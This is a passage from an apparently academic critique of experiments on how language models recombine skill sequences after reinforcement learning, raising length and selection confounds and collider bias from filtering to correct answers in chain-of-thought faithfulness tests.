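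The model trained with reinforcement learning used a wider variety of two-skill and three-skill sequences than the model trained without it, but the two used a similar variety of longer sequences. This is consistent with the model reusing short sequences of skills in new contexts. But a model that writes longer solutions will also tend to produce more distinct pairs of skills, and Kong and colleagues don't report a count adjusted for length. The two models may also differ in other parts of their training.

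### Selection was not tested against confounding

Together, these experiments are good evidence that recombination depends on which combinations a model has seen and on practice with reward. None of them compares a selection variable with a confounder or with a plan that causes the steps. A solver who first chose a plan and then followed it would need the same coverage of combinations and benefit from the same practice.

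In the string task, the plan does come first, because a program picks the operations and routing rules before computing each intermediate string from them. The prompt also lists the chosen operations, so the model, unlike the analyst in the identification theorem, doesn't have to infer them from the traces. It has to learn what each function does and how to carry the results forward.

Filtering traces is a clearer case of selection. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a model relies on its written reasoning. A correct answer can come from that reasoning or from a shortcut, so correctness is a collider, and keeping only correct answers can create an association between the two. Problem difficulty is a confounder in these tests because it affects both whether the answer is correct and whether it changes appropriately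 when a researcher alters the reasoning. Kong and colleagues also kept only solutions with correct answers in their fine-tuning data, but they report no comparison with unfiltered solutions.
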